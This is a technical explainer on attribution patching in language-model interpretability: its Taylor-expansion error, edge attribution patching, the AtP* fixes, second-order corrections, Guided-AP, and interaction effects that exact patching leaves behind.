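Let M(a) be the quantity the researcher measures, such as the margin between two names, when a component's activation is a and the rest of the input stays the same. If patching changes the activation by δ, the exact effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching replaces this with

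estimated effect = ∇M · δ,

which multiplies each rate in the gradient by the change in the matching entry of the activation and adds up the results. This is the same calculation as gradient times input, except that the corrupted activation replaces zero as the reference and the sign is reversed.

A Taylor expansion shows what the estimate leaves out:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

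The Hessian H measures curvature, meaning how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each entry of the activation changes. The remainder depends on how much H varies along δ, and is at most L|δ|³/6 if H changes by at most L per unit of distance.

Suppose the output is a² and patching changes a from 3 to 1. The exact effect is 1 − 9 = −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the gradient estimate is 6 × (−2) = −12. The curvature is 2 everywhere, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, which accounts for the whole error. If patching moved a only half as far, from 3 to 2, the error would be 1, a quarter as large, while doubling the curvature would double the error.

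### Good circuits from poor estimates

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to connections, which they call edges. Their method, edge attribution patching, scores every edge and keeps those with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. They compared it with ACDC, which patches edges exactly, one at a time, and removes those that hardly affect the result.

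Edge attribution patching and ACDC were compared on three tasks for which earlier researchers had already worked out circuits. One was choosing between the names Mary and John, another involved Python docstrings, and the third was completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuits best in two of the tasks, and ACDC did best in the other.

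The estimates themselves were poor. On the docstring task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the slope of 0.531 suggests they were typically about twice as large as the exact effects. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved some of the worst-estimated activations towards their corrupted values, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overestimated the total change.

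These results are compatible because finding a circuit only requires separating the important edges from the many that do almost nothing. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the known circuits are an imperfect standard. The paper's results support using attribution patching to choose candidate edges, but not using its scores as measurements. Syed and colleagues recommend running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching leaves, which improved the results on the docstring task.

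The choice of output measure can also make attribution patching fail completely. Some researchers use KL divergence, which measures how far patching moves the model's predictions from the original ones. It is 0 for the unaltered model and never negative, so the unaltered model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and every component gets an estimate of 0. A variant called EAP-IG avoids this by averaging gradients between the clean and corrupted activations, as Integrated Gradients does for inputs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes both versions and slower search methods, so researchers can compare the circuits they produce.

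### Important components with small estimates

Severely underestimating a component's effect is worse than overestimating it, because the researcher may never check that component, while an overestimate does little harm if the researcher then patches the component exactly. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these severe underestimates.

One is saturation in attention heads. A head compares one token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and earlier ones. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which determine how much information the head takes from each token. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

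For example, if a score falls from 8 to −2, the attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12. But the slope at 8 is only 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a fall of about 0.003 instead of 0.88. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly with the corrupted query or key, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

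The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient slightly overestimates the size of the indirect effect, giving −1, the estimated total is 0 and the component appears irrelevant.

Kramár and colleagues disrupt such cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They sum the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect passes through a single layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1 and blocking any other gives 0. The new estimate is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the component no longer looks irrelevant.

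They call attribution patching with both fixes AtP*. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than alternatives such as patching random groups. With the fixes, it missed fewer of them. Cancellation often depends on the prompt, so the second fix helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts.

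Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well the methods rank components, not how accurately they estimate effect sizes. They expect the method to work better for neurons and attention heads than for whole layers, because replacing a larger component can cause a larger, less linear change.

### Adding the curvature

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). This local curvature would predict the error if the error came from the component itself. Using it to correct the estimates produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than not correcting them.

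They therefore add the second-order term from the Taylor expansion:

corrected effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

A program can compute the required term without writing out H, which would be impractical because an activation with 1,000 entries has a million second derivatives. It computes the gradient, multiplies it by δ to get a single number, and differentiates that number in a second backward pass. This gives the vector Hδ, and multiplying that by δ gives the required term. The calculation takes about as much computation as three backward passes. On Pythia-410M, it took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for ordinary attribution patching.

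The correction reduced the typical error by 72–90% for attention heads and by 56–67% for neurons patched before their activation function. It reduced the error by only 2–7% for neurons patched after the activation function, because those estimates were already accurate.

These figures are medians, and many of the components have small effects. The improvement is less consistent for the five components with the largest exact effects, which matter most to a researcher looking for a circuit. The table gives the average error for these five as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

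| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

For Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. This can happen when patching changes an activation so much that the curvature at the starting point is very different from the curvature further along. Suppose the output is a⁵ and patching changes a from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1. The first-order estimate is −5. The second-order term adds 10, so the corrected estimate is +5, which is further from the exact effect and has the wrong sign.

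To reduce the error, Zhang and Wang divide the change into K equal steps and recalculate both terms at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate in this example is −0.85. The bound on the remainder falls to L|δ|³/(6K²), so doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter.

### Comparison with Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients can also estimate the effect of patching a single component, by averaging the gradient as that component moves from its clean to its corrupted value. When both methods used ten backward passes per component, the five-step correction was significantly more accurate on two of nine combinations of model and task, with no significant difference on the other seven.

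Zhang and Wang also report that, for Pythia-410M on the name task, the five-step correction had an error of 18.0%, compared with 18.5% for Integrated Gradients with 35 points, and used less than a third of the computation. This is weak evidence that the correction is more accurate, because Integrated Gradients with only ten points had an error of 17.3%. In theory, both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so the error of about 40% that both leave on the Gemma task probably comes from something other than step size.

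Zhang and Wang describe Integrated Gradients as infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B, because ten points for each of 1,024 heads would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which adds up to about 25 days on one graphics card for each task. Patching the same heads exactly takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so this correction is not a useful shortcut here, as it takes more computation than the exact measurement it would replace.

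Correcting all the components with one shared calculation would be fastest, but it gives a different answer. The product Hδ then includes the changes in all the components, so each one's correction also reflects its interactions with the others. EAP-IG has a similar property because it moves all the activations together. The table shows what happens to component a when a and b are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one.

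| Output | Exact effect of patching a alone | Attribution patching | Shared second-order correction | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(a + b, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| a × b | −1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

For a × b, attribution patching is exact, and the shared correction makes it worse. For min(a + b, 1), EAP-IG disagrees with exact patching but gives credit to component a, which exact patching misses because b can substitute for it. This disagreement is an error if the researcher wants the effect of one replacement, but not if they want a share of the effect of replacing everything.

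### A warning sign for bad estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to judge whether an estimate is reliable. Their reliability score is

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|,

so a higher score means a less reliable estimate. It is 4/12 ≈ 0.33 in the a² example and 10/5 = 2 in the a⁵ example.

On Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than 50%. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. The score is therefore better for choosing which estimates to check than which to discard.

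For example, one attention head in GPT-2-small had an exact effect of 0.765 on the name task, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, still far short of the exact effect.

Zhang and Wang suggest calculating the score for every component and correcting only the estimates for those above a threshold. But the score's numerator is the size of the correction, so calculating the score already requires calculating the correction. A more useful next step for components above the threshold is to patch them exactly.

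### Learning from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use a few exact patching measurements to correct the estimates for components they never patch. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on patterns in the errors. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components tend to be wrong in the same direction, and a component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task.

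For a single prompt, Guided-AP uses 256 exact measurements in each layer. It divides the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates and samples 64 neurons, eight from each group. The other 192 measurements go to the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP adds the median error of the 64 sampled neurons to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The median is safer than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors were 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, the median would be 0.3 but the mean would be 0.64.

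Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. They compared it with a method that spends the same amount of time taking exact measurements of the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on the name task, 20% lower on a grammar task and 26% lower on factual completion. When they scored the same estimates against a more precise numerical reference, its error was 10–23% lower. On two larger Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, its error was 11–24% lower.

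The absolute gains are small because the estimates in this experiment were already good. For a smaller set of Gemma prompts, the table gives the total error as a percentage of the total size of the exact effects, and the time per layer for the name task.

| Method | Names | Facts | Grammar | Seconds per layer, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 1.83 | 1.40 | 0.3 |
| Checking the largest estimates | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
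| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32 | 1.76 | 1.03 | 18.7 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 125.2 |

Both Guided-AP and checking the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. A researcher who only wants those ten therefore gains little from Guided-AP, which is more useful for estimating the effects of a whole layer. The table also shows that separate second-order corrections are slower than exact patching. Correcting 256 neurons took 18.7 seconds, or about 0.07 seconds per neuron, while exact patching took less than 0.01 seconds per neuron. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, calculating one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

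Guided-AP needs a representative sample. When the researchers instead calculated the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the other neurons, the results got worse in eight of nine settings.

### Errors that recur across prompts

A second version of Guided-AP estimates each component's average effect over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this correction reduced the error of the average estimates by 75–79% for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and it required no exact measurements on the new prompts.

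The result depends heavily on the task. The correction increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task and had no clear benefit for either model on the grammar task. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. For example, if the true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.05 or 0.15 helps, but a correction of 0.25 makes the error larger.

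Guided-AP may have failed because of how it selected heads to measure. It measured the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, so some heads may have been measured only on prompts where their estimates were unusually large. Their errors on those prompts may differ from their errors elsewhere. On factual completion, the measurements covered only 13–18% of the heads, and the others kept their original estimates.

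The exact measurements also take time. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues projected that it would save enough time to make up for them after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, it is better to spend that time checking the largest estimates on the prompts themselves.

### Screening first and checking afterwards

Most of these results support using gradients to decide which components to patch exactly. A researcher can do this in four steps:

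1. Run attribution patching on every component and rank the estimates by absolute size.
2. Flag the largest estimates, along with any that are doubtful, such as those for queries and keys of saturated attention heads.
3. Patch the flagged components exactly and replace their estimates with the measured effects.
4. Patch random groups of the remaining components to look for important ones that the estimates missed.

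Activation patching on only the 30 heads with the largest estimates would have included the GPT-2-small head with the poor estimate, which ranked 27th. This takes 30 runs per prompt instead of 144. The reduction in runs is much greater for neurons, because the number of exact checks can stay fixed as the number of neurons grows.

Kramár and colleagues developed the fourth step to limit the risk of missing an important component. They compare the average effect of random groups that include a component with that of random groups that do not. A large difference suggests that the component matters. If the differences are small, a statistical test gives an upper limit on the effect of any missed component, at a confidence level such as 99%. The test assumes that the effects of the components in a group roughly add up, so it can miss components that replace one another.

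Exact checks can also show that the screening is unreliable. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and used attribution patching to find the layers that responded. The estimates closely matched exact patching for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. Validating the shortcut only on GR00T N1.7 could have led to wrong conclusions about π0.5.

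### Problems that exact patching leaves

All these methods estimate the effect of a particular replacement. Even a perfect estimate of that effect may not be what we want to know, because it includes any disturbance that the replacement causes, such as the spoofing that Li and Janson measured in GPT-2-small.

The effect of patching one component also depends on the state of the others. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that

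effect of noising = effect of denoising + interaction.

Of the previous section's two outputs, min(a + b, 1) has an interaction of −1 and responds only to denoising, while a × b has an interaction of +1 and responds only to noising. The interaction can grow with the curvature of the later layers, the change in the component and the change in the activations that bypass it. Much the same conditions make attribution patching inaccurate, but switching to exact patching does not remove the interaction.

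Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads using exact patching in both directions. In GPT-2-small, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it used different names. With different names, the correlation was just 0.15 in the larger GPT-2-medium. Reversing the direction of patching can therefore change which heads a researcher identifies as important, even without approximation error.

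Neither direction is always better. Noising gives low scores to the backup heads described in the previous section because the main heads are still working. Denoising gives scores near zero to heads that detect a repeated name, because those heads affect the output only when other heads are active too.

The effects of replacing components one at a time also need not add up to the effect of replacing them together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of replacing a set is the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets. In practice, many of the interactions may be small. Gong and colleagues found that the effects of randomly chosen heads in GPT-2-small roughly added up, but those of the name movers and their backups did not. The sum is therefore least reliable for heads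 that do the same job, and such heads often belong to the same circuit.

Replacing more components can even do less damage. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced all 144 heads in GPT-2-small, the margin on the name task fell by 3.68, less than when they replaced only the 26 heads in the known circuit. So even if the individual effects are accurate, a researcher has to replace a circuit's components together and run the model to find out what the circuit contributes.
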